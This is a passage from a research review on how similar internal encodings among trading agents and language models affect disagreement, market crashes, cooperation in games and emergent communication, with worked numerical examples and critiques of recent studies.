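In Qiu and Han's market, overlooking a reason to buy is the more relevant possibility. Changes in the asset's underlying value are random, so no encoding could forecast them. The predictable part of returns comes from trading and from the market maker's inventory. For example, heavy selling pushes the price below the underlying value, and some of that fall reverses in the next period. If no trader has a feature that captures recent selling, nobody will buy in anticipation of the rebound. A group with varied encodings is more likely to include some traders who will.

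### What traders learn from a shock

A shared encoding has a clearer effect when traders update their readouts. With a learning rate of η, an error e (the outcome minus the forecast) in state S changes a trader's forecast in another state, S′, by

η · e · c, where c = h(S) · h(S′).

The number c measures how far a lesson from S carries over to S′. Suppose two traders have the same features, the same learning rate and the same outcome to learn from. Write D(S) for the first trader's forecast minus the second's in state S. Their errors differ by −D(S), because the outcome is the same for both and cancels out. The update therefore gives

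new D(S′) = D(S′) − η · c · D(S).

The outcome doesn't appear in this equation, so returns of −10 and −100 leave the same gap between the forecasts, even though they move the forecasts by very different amounts.

If the traders have different features, a lesson may carry over by c₁ for one and c₂ for the other. The gap then becomes

new D(S′) = D(S′) − η · c̄ · D(S) + η · ē · (c₁ − c₂),

where c̄ is the average of c₁ and c₂, and ē is the traders' average error. The last term grows with the size of the error, so a surprising outcome can create disagreement that didn't exist before.

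In this example, two pairs of traders make the same forecasts before the shock. One trader in each pair forecasts 1 in state S and 2 in state S′, and the other forecasts 0 in S and 1 in S′. The outcome in S is −10, the learning rate is 0.5, and every feature vector has length 1.

| Pair | Carry-over from S to S′ | Errors in S | Forecasts in S′ before | Forecasts in S′ after | Disagreement after |
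|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same features | 0.8 and 0.8 | −11 and −10 | 2 and 1 | −2.4 and −3.0 | 0.6 |
| Different features | 0.8 and 0 | −11 and −10 | 2 and 1 | −2.4 and 1 | 3.4 |

Real features can produce these numbers. A trader with features (1, 0) in S and (0.8, 0.6) in S′ has a carry-over of 0.8, and the readout (1, 2) gives it forecasts of 1 in S and 2 in S′. A trader with features (1, 0) in S and (0, 1) in S′ has a carry-over of 0, and the readout (0, 1) gives it forecasts of 0 in S and 1 in S′.

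The difference affects prices as soon as S′ occurs. Suppose the traders hold no shares and k and v are both 1, so each aims for a position of half its forecast. The traders with the same features sell 1.2 and 1.5 shares, or 2.7 in total. In the other pair, one sells 1.2 shares and the other buys 0.5, so net sales are 0.7. If λ and ψ are also 1 and the market maker starts with no shares, the price falls 5.4 below the underlying value in the first case and 1.4 below it in the second.

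The larger fall is justified if S′ really is as bad as S, because the traders who carried the lesson over were then right to lower their forecasts. If the loss in S was a one-off, they have overreacted together.

Sharing an encoding can also make everyone ignore a shock. If both traders had a carry-over of 0, their forecasts in S′ would stay at 2 and 1 and neither would sell. Suppose half of all possible encodings have a carry-over of 0.8 and half have 0. If 100 traders share one encoding chosen at random, either all of them react or none do. If each trader gets its own random encoding, between 40 and 60 will react about 96% of the time. An average of 50 traders react in both cases, but only a shared encoding regularly makes all or none of them react. This seems to be the best argument for Qiu and Han's prediction, because they are mainly concerned with rare, severe losses.

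### Limits of the learning argument

Different features don't always increase disagreement. If the carry-overs were 0.8 and 0.7, the forecasts in S′ would be −2.4 and −2.5, closer together than those of the pair with the same features. In this example, the pair with different features disagrees by more than 0.6 and has the less pessimistic second trader only if that trader's carry-over is below about 0.56. A group could therefore have a sizeable representation distance and gain nothing from it if its encodings differ in ways that barely affect how lessons carry over.

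Sharing the same features doesn't always reduce disagreement either. After the update, the gap in S itself equals the old gap multiplied by 1 − η|h(S)|², regardless of the size of the outcome. With features of length 1 and a learning rate η of 0.5, the gap halves. If the shock triples the length of the features, the factor is −3.5, so the traders overshoot and their disagreement grows.

The result also depends on equal learning rates, which Qiu and Han's traders generally don't have. If the second trader with the same features had a learning rate of 0.25, its forecast in S′ would fall only to −1, leaving a gap of 1.4. After an outcome of −100, the gap would be 19.4. Different learning rates can therefore create disagreement even when everyone shares an encoding. This probably makes the effect of similar encodings weakest in the case that β_W measures, and the interaction between similar encodings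 and similar learning rates may be the more informative result.

The traders also don't learn from exactly the same outcome, because each one subtracts its own estimated trading cost from the return before calculating its error. Qiu and Han intend this to discourage heavy trading, but it gives sellers a reason to sell more, because subtracting a cost always lowers the trader's next forecast. After heavy selling, this adjustment could push prices down in both groups, whatever their encodings. Running the simulation without the adjustment would show how much of any crash it causes.

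Finally, traders update their readouts only after they see the next return, so what they learn from a shock can't affect their first response to it. Qiu and Han plan a sequence of shocks, so learning could affect later responses. To isolate the effect of learning, they could run a second set of simulations with the readouts frozen and compare the results.

### Good forecasts before a change, poor decisions after it

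An encoding that works well in stable conditions can do worse than another when conditions change. Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, prove this for an agent that must infer which of two types of opponent it faces. The opponent is type 0 for a long time and then switches to type 1. In each round, the agent earns 1 if its action matches the type and loses 1 if it doesn't. Only action 1 reveals the type, so the agent sometimes takes it just to check.

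The proof compares two representations. The *collapsed* one treats both types as equally likely to produce the signal "0". The *separated* one expects "0" from type 0 and "1" from type 1. Under both, the agent always assigns at least a small probability to each type.

Suppose each representation allows a 10% chance of an unexpected signal, and the agent never gives either type a probability below 10%. Before the switch, every check produces the signal "0". The collapsed representation gives this signal a probability of 0.9 each time. The separated one gives it at most 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because type 1 always has a probability of at least 0.1. The collapsed representation therefore predicts better until the switch.

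After the switch, an agent with the collapsed representation learns nothing from the signal "1", because both types seem equally likely to produce it. If it checks in 15% of rounds, it chooses wrongly in the other 85% and loses 170 points over 100 rounds. An agent with the separated representation changes its mind after at most two checks. Even if it checks in only 10% of rounds, its expected loss is at most 36 points.

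Shukla and colleagues then ruled out one explanation, that the two agents had gathered different amounts of evidence. When both receive the same number of informative signals before the switch, the collapsed representation still predicts better and leads to worse decisions afterwards. They don't claim that learning usually produces the collapsed representation, but in their experiments one of the comparison methods did merge its types, so it couldn't tell them apart.

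For trading, the proof supports the idea that a record of good forecasts in calm markets can hide a serious omission. It is weaker evidence about sharing, because it concerns one agent's representation and doesn't hold forecasts equal. Traders who all had the collapsed representation would stay wrong together, while traders who all had the separated one would adapt quickly. The information a shared representation omits may therefore matter more than the sharing itself.

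### Simulated markets with one model or several

Several simulations from 2025 and 2026 give language models the same market information and vary which models trade. They change whole models, including encodings and readouts, and none holds forecast disagreement equal. They can still test whether a variety of models keeps a market stable, as many people hope.

In Saxena and colleagues' market, six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The price depends only on their average forecast:

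price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

If all six agents forecast 60, the underlying value, the price is 60. Two groups with the same average forecast produce the same price however much their members disagree, so disagreement can stabilise this market only by changing the average.

When all six agents used the same model, 14 of the 15 models tested either produced a price bubble in every run or never produced one. Agents with the same model still made different forecasts in all but one case, but this disagreement didn't change the outcome. When six different models traded together, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, even though only two of the six produced bubbles on their own.

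The mixed market was less predictable partly because models adapted to one another. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini forecast values at or near 60 when trading with copies of themselves, but followed the trend when five of the six agents were a bubble-forming model. Gemini-3-Flash earned more by doing so and made prices more volatile, while GPT-5 Mini made them less volatile. We therefore can't predict a mixed group's behaviour by averaging how its members behave in separate markets.

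Mixing models doesn't always destabilise a market. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), both single-model and mixed markets usually settled near the underlying value. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated how agents react to a false headline and found that groups mixing three models crashed the market about as often as single-model groups did.

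Shared information can matter more than which model the agents use. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* replaced random traders with language models, using one model family in each market. When the information was accurate, prices stayed closer to the asset's underlying value as the share of language models rose. The paper then gave every agent commentary claiming that its information overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30%. In markets made up entirely of language models, pricing errors were then five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

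The paper also explains why adding other model families might not fix this. It divides the part of each agent's trading that isn't a response to mispricing into three components: one common to its model family, one common to all agents in the same environment, and one of its own. If the three have equal variance, this part of trading has a correlation of 2/3 between agents from the same family and 1/3 between agents from different families. Mixing families removes the first source of correlation but leaves the second. In the matched design, a group with varied encodings would still have whatever errors come from the shared signal.

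A mixed group can also lose diversity when some models stop trading. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, built markets with five agents from each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Mistral) and changed only the wording of company news. Adding an explanation to a layoff announcement raised Mistral's share of orders from 17.5% to 57.4% and moved the group from 54 net sales to 55 net purchases. Rewording an announcement of new financing raised Qwen's share by 48 percentage points, but net sales rose only from 26 to 29 because the families' responses offset one another.

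Disagreement among all the agents in a market may therefore differ from disagreement among those who trade. In the financing experiment, agents in all-Mistral markets submitted only purchases, and agents in all-Qwen markets submitted only sales. Two groups could have the same average forecast disagreement and still submit very different orders if the dissenters in one group chose not to trade. This can't easily happen in Qiu and Han's market, where every trader adjusts its position in every period, but it could happen among real firms.

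Matching on ordinary market statistics wouldn't be enough either. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) describes two types of market, one with traders who follow the herd and one with traders who bet against it. Returns and turnover are identical in both, but periods of stress last longer with more herding, because each fall makes another more likely. An individual herd-follower still has only short periods of stress, because it sells part of its position after each loss. If it sells a quarter of its maximum position each time, it is out of the market after four losses at most. A regulator who looked only at each firm's losses could miss how long the market stays under stress.

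Language models should allow a closer test of the matched design. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), agents state price forecasts for several future periods before they trade, and trading volume tends to be higher when their forecasts disagree more. A researcher could use such forecasts to find single-model and mixed-model markets with equal disagreement in calm periods, then apply the same shock to both. Unless the researcher also measured the models' features, the comparison could not separate differences in encoding from other differences between the models.

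## Language-model agents: similar encodings with behaviour taken into account

Researchers have studied encodings and behaviour together in *open-weight* language models, whose weights anyone can download. None of their experiments matches agents on forecast disagreement the way Qiu and Han propose, but two come fairly close. One adjusts for the gap between models' choices, and the other separates the problems on which models agree from those on which they don't.

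### Eight games for pairs of models

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues paired each of 23 open-weight models with itself and with every other, for 276 pairs. The models came from eight families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The CKA scores described earlier, on four sets of probe inputs, come from this study. The researchers computed them separately from the games and averaged them over every combination of layers. A model can score below 1 with itself on this average because its early layers differ from its late ones. A second average, which compares each layer only with its closest match, gave similar results.

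Four of the games reward cooperation:

- **Word guessing.** One model picks a secret word that starts with a given letter and offers a one-word hint. The other guesses the word. They play once for each letter of the alphabet.
- **Public goods.** Each model starts with $100 and decides how much to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 30%, and the two models split it equally. A contributor gets back only 65 cents of each dollar it puts in, so a selfish player contributes nothing. After five rounds, two models that always contribute everything have about $371 each, and two that never contribute have $100 each.
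- **Divide-a-dollar.** In each of five rounds, both models demand a share of $1. They receive what they asked for if the demands add up to $1 or less, and otherwise get nothing.
- **Beauty contest.** In each of five rounds, both models choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to land on two-thirds of the average. The score is 100 minus the distance from that target.

In every game except word guessing, each model sees the other's choice and reasoning after each round.

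Potter and colleagues then fitted the equation

outcome = α + β × CKA + u + v + error,

where u and v capture how well each of the two models does in general. A model that is generous to everyone therefore doesn't make similarity look helpful. The predictions below are for the lowest and highest CKA among the pairs, 0.106 and 0.92, with general text as the probe inputs.

| Game | Outcome | Least similar pair | Most similar pair | β | β after adjusting for the gap between choices |
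|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | Correct guesses out of 26 | 9.0 | 14.8 | 7.2 | Not tested |
| Public goods | Dollars per player | 154 | 197 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| Divide-a-dollar | Dollars per player | 1.52 | 1.87 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Beauty contest | Points out of 500 | 421 | 436 | 18.7 | 9.0 |

Before the adjustment, all four effects were statistically significant with every set of probe inputs.

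The other four games were writing tasks, such as composing a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree. Two models brainstormed separately, saw each other's ideas, and then each wrote a final version. Pairs of similar models produced less variety. Among ten haiku, the predicted number of distinct ones fell from 5.6 for the least similar pair to 2.8 for the most similar. The effect was smaller for fictional biographies and for the benefits of a vacation, and could not be distinguished from zero for short stories. Quality showed no clear trend. In all four tasks, a model with a similar partner also stayed closer to what it would have written alone.

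### Why the gap between choices is a weak control

Similar encodings might predict cooperation only because similar models make similar choices. To test this, Potter and colleagues added the absolute gap between the two models' choices to the equation for the three games with numerical choices. In public goods and divide-a-dollar, the effect of encoding similarity barely changed and the gap had no significant effect. In the beauty contest, the effect of encoding similarity fell by half and was no longer significant, but the gap had a significant effect. They concluded that behavioural similarity doesn't drive the trend in the first two games. They attributed the exception to the beauty contest's single equilibrium, in which both players choose 0.

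The scoring rules suggest another explanation. In divide-a-dollar, success depends on the sum of the demands. Two models that each demand 50 cents share the whole dollar, while two that each demand 60 cents get nothing, though the gap is zero in both cases. A pair demanding 30 and 70 cents has a large gap and also shares the whole dollar. In public goods, a pair ends the first round with $230 in total whether each contributes $50 or one contributes $100 and the other nothing.

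In the beauty contest, the gap can determine the score directly. If one model chooses 0 and the other 30, the target is 10, so the models miss it by 10 and 20, and their combined loss of 30 points equals the gap. This holds whenever one number is at most half the other. The adjustment therefore made little difference in the two games where the gap predicts success poorly, and a large difference in the game where it predicts it well. This is weak evidence that similar encodings matter beyond similar behaviour.

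A more basic reason to doubt that conclusion is that the models' weights stay fixed during a game and the players exchange only text. An encoding can therefore affect a partner only through what the model writes, just as a trader's encoding affects its orders only through its forecast. Any effect that remains after adjusting for behaviour must come from behaviour that the adjustment missed.

A better control would be to show both models the same invented histories of play and compare the probabilities they give to each possible choice. Using histories from a third player would also avoid the problem that the gap arises during the game and is partly caused by the encodings.

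Word guessing needs its own control because it showed the largest relative effect and had no adjustment for behaviour. Potter and colleagues argue that similar models have no automatic advantage, since giving a hint and interpreting one are different skills. But two models may also tend to choose the same word for a given letter. If both tend to choose "mystery" for M, one can guess the other's word from a poor hint. Asking the second model to guess without any hint would show how much of the success comes from this shared tendency.

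### Shared training as a common cause

Training on similar text could give two models both similar encodings and similar standards for a fair demand. CKA would then predict cooperation without causing it. Potter and colleagues checked several possible common causes, including whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family, shared a tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces) or differed in size. Similarity in encodings remained the strongest predictor of both cooperation and novelty. The increase in cooperation from the lowest to the highest similarity was 0.06 standard deviations in the main runs but 0.34 in a repeat with less random sampling, so its size is uncertain.

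They also adjusted for the difference between the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The effects on cooperation remained in three games. In the beauty contest, the estimate fell to 13.4 and its 95% confidence interval included zero.

None of these checks measures overlap in training data, the most obvious common cause. Vu, Li and colleagues found that models with more overlap tend to have more similar representations. Model family names are a poor guide to this overlap. The models from Google and Writer that gave almost identical wrong answers had no known public link. Potter and colleagues accept that similarity probably reflects aspects of design and training that they couldn't measure, and suggest using CKA as a practical indicator of them. A developer could reasonably use CKA this way to choose a team of models, but it doesn't show whether changing a model's encoding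 would change how the team behaves.

It is also not clear that similarity in early layers matters most. Similarity in the first third of the layers had the largest coefficients in most games, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that a shared grasp of basic word meanings matters most. In word guessing, the coefficients were 10.5 for early layers, 4.5 for middle layers and 3.5 for late ones. But all three were between 7.6 and 7.9 times their standard errors, so similarity at each depth predicted success about equally reliably. The early-layer coefficient is probably larger because early-layer similarity varies less from pair to pair, so a full point of CKA there is a more extreme difference.

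### Similar encodings and different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) had 16 open-weight models separately answer 800 problems, divided equally among mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded each model's features at the end of each question, just before the model began to write. Most of their results come from the 91 pairs among 14 of the models.

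| Condition | CKA | Compared with | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models give different answers | 0.951 | Models give the same answer | 0.906 |
| Both models are wrong | 0.959 | Both models are right | 0.897 |
| Hard problems (0 to 4 of 14 models right) | 0.897 | Easy problems (10 to 14 right) | 0.830 |
| Layers before the decision stage | 0.875 | Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Untrained networks with random weights | 0.864 | Trained networks | 0.612 |

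Usama and Chang conclude that similarity between language models mostly reflects how they process the input and doesn't show that they reason alike. Models of the same general design encode a question similarly, but their encodings diverge as they prepare an answer. On hard problems, the models' attention also spread more evenly over the words of the question, which Usama and Chang think makes different models' features more alike. The evidence for this is only a correlation from six models.

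The first row of the table is the most relevant to matched disagreement. In 83 of the 91 pairs, the two models had more similar encodings on the problems where their answers differed. Agents A and D, which have the same features but opposite forecasts, show how this can happen. An earlier study of robustness found a similar result for image networks on one large set of photographs.

The difference between 0.951 and 0.906 could partly come from the choice of problems, though. Each score uses a different subset, and the subset sizes vary from pair to pair. Chance similarity is higher in smaller samples. For unrelated random features, 3,000 per model, the expected CKA is about 0.94 with 200 problems and 0.83 with 600. The effect is weaker for real features, and it could widen or narrow the difference, depending on which subset is smaller. The mix of subjects may also differ, because two models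 that both get a calculation wrong will seldom arrive at the same wrong number. Comparing equal numbers of problems within one subject would control for both sample size and subject. Sample size is less of a concern when comparing hard and easy problems, since those groups have 201 and 224 problems.

The fall from 0.875 to 0.274 is also hard to interpret. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and they start the decision stage at the layer where the classifier first beats chance. That is where the model's features begin to predict its success, which may not be where its answer is determined. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

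The random networks give the clearest support for the conclusion about input processing. They have learned nothing, yet their average CKA is 0.864, about the same as that of trained networks before the decision stage. A score this high is therefore not evidence that two models learned the same thing. Usama and Chang didn't apply the correction for shared inputs, which might have revealed learned similarities that ordinary CKA hides.

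Usama and Chang's measurements don't fully support their conclusion about reasoning. They recorded each model's features before it had written anything, but a model usually works through a multi-step problem while it writes. Two models could therefore follow the same steps or different ones, whether or not they encode the question alike.

### The exception for mathematics

In mathematics, the pattern for hard and easy problems reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to resemble one another, while questions about science or common sense allow many. Yamins and Nayebi formalised a similar proposal, that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

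Usama and Chang acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after the fact. It also has the same difficulty with timing, because most of the arithmetic happens after the measurement. They predict that formal logic should behave like mathematics, which would be a fairer test. The pattern in the other subjects was also uneven, with a difference between hard and easy problems of 0.110 in science but only 0.007 in common sense.

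Because of the exception, a general finding about language models may not apply to trading agents that forecast prices. Their work can include partly arithmetic tasks, such as estimating a company's value from its accounts, as well as non-arithmetic ones, such as judging the tone of an announcement.

### Information that models share but may not use

Usama and Chang also tested whether models encode their own chances of success in the same way. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's features whether that model would answer correctly, and applied it to a second model. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, a gain of about 25 correct predictions out of 800.

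Even this small gain may not come from shared reasoning. If both models are worse at mathematics, a classifier that only recognises mathematics problems will transfer from one to the other. The models also have different numbers of features, in no common order, and Usama and Chang don't explain how they applied one model's classifier to another's features.

They then removed the part of a model's features that best predicted success and counted how many answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, only 1.5% of answers changed, or about one in 70 if the test covered all 14 models. On a larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% changed, ranging from 3% to 7% across eight models.

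Usama and Chang infer that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. The experiment is a poor test of that idea, because information about whether a model will succeed is different from the information it needs to find the answer. A student who lost all sense of how an exam was going might still write the same answers. The tests also used only problems that the models had solved, and on many of these the right answer may have scored far above the alternatives. Switching off a single *attention head*, a component that controls which earlier words a model draws on, did change up to 63% of answers in one model, but Usama and Chang note that this disrupts much more than information about correctness.

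Finding the same information in two trading agents' features doesn't show that either agent's forecast depends on it. B's second feature, for example, has no effect on B's forecast. A researcher who finds a common blind spot or feature still has to alter it and see whether the forecasts change.

### Agents that align by communicating

In both studies, the models' encodings were fixed before the experiment began. In research on *emergent communication*, agents start without a common language and develop one by playing a game together, so their encodings can change as they interact. Typically, a speaker sees an image and sends a string of symbols, which a listener uses to pick out that image from a small set. Both agents learn from whether the listener was right.

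*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) found that the agents' encodings of images came to match each other almost perfectly but didn't capture what the images showed. After training on real photographs, the agents could even communicate about random noise. Two pictures of avocados could be as different to them as any two images. The agents probably relied on low-level details, such as the brightness of certain pixels, that were enough to win the game.

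Kouwenhoven's *Collaborative meaning-making* (2025) repeated the experiment with a more modern vision network, in a chapter first published as *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024). Each agent passed features from the same frozen network through its own trainable layer. During training on 960 photographs, RSA between the two agents rose, while RSA between each agent and the original image features fell.

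Kouwenhoven then added a penalty to discourage this drift:

penalty = (1 − RSA between the agents) + (1 − RSA between speaker and images) + (1 − RSA between listener and images).

The penalty kept both agents' encodings close to the images, but the agents communicated no better. They still struggled with a harder test that uses pairs of pictures such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Their messages did become more structured by a standard measure of whether similar images get similar messages. Without the penalty, that measure correlated at 0.84 with the similarity between the agents' encodings. Researchers who use it to judge an invented language may therefore be partly measuring how alike the agents' encodings have become.

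In these games, the agents moved away from their inputs and towards each other, so similar encodings don't always reflect only shared inputs. In a single snapshot, two copies of agent C would look much like these agents, with identical encodings that both leave out x1 − x2. Comparing the agents only with each other would miss this omission, so it makes sense to compare each agent with its signals as well.

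A fall in RSA doesn't prove that an agent has lost information, though. Agent B's features match its signals poorly by RSA but still preserve both numbers. Trying to predict an image's contents from an agent's features would help show whether information was distorted or lost.

It is also unclear how far the result depends on giving both agents the same starting features. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that most earlier experiments used fixed vision networks, and instead varies how the agents process images. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) gives the agents different vision networks, which is closer to a population with varied encodings, and uses RSA to test whether their captions preserve both agents' views of the images or favour one. *Successful Misunderstandings*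 (2025) questions the assumption that agents who coordinate well must interpret their messages in the same way. Agents who coordinate despite interpreting messages differently are the communication equivalent of agents that agree for different reasons.

### What each design can establish

The communication games offer the best evidence about cause, but they show that interaction can make encodings alike, and Qiu and Han are interested in the opposite direction. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, the encodings came first, so cooperation can't have produced their similarity, but shared training could have produced both the similarity and the cooperation. Usama and Chang's models never interacted, so their results concern only whether similar encodings and similar answers occur together.

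Open-weight models would allow a stronger experiment that does not rely on family names or guesses about training data. A researcher could train several copies of one model further on different data, then keep groups that respond alike to a common set of situations but differ in CKA. If the copies played the games with fixed weights, CKA should have little effect, and any large effect would indicate a difference in behaviour that did not show up in the common situations. All the copies could then learn from the same surprising result and play again. If groups with similar encodings changed their behaviour together more than the others, that would support the learning argument for Qiu and Han's prediction.

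### From small open models to the strongest ones

Both studies used models that are much less capable than the strongest of late 2026. Usama and Chang also checked two models with about 70 billion parameters and found a difference of 0.062 between hard and easy problems, close to the 0.067 in the main group. That is reassuring, but it covers only two models. The smaller models answered between 24.5% and 70.9% of the problems correctly. The strongest current models would solve nearly all of the mathematics problems, which come from a collection for schoolchildren, so hard problems for these models would have to come from a much more difficult test.

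The results of the games could change even more. One of Potter and colleagues' models, GPT-OSS-20B, always chose 0 in the beauty contest. Two models that both do this get a perfect score however much their encodings differ. In public goods, more similar models might cooperate less. Potter and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, tended to contribute less and benefit from what others put in. Two similar models that both did so would finish with $100 each.

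The coefficients in these studies therefore shouldn't be used to predict how the strongest models will behave together. The objections to the measurements don't depend on a model's size, so they apply better to the strongest models. Outside researchers can match these models on their answers and choices, but only the companies that hold the weights can measure whether the models' encodings are alike.
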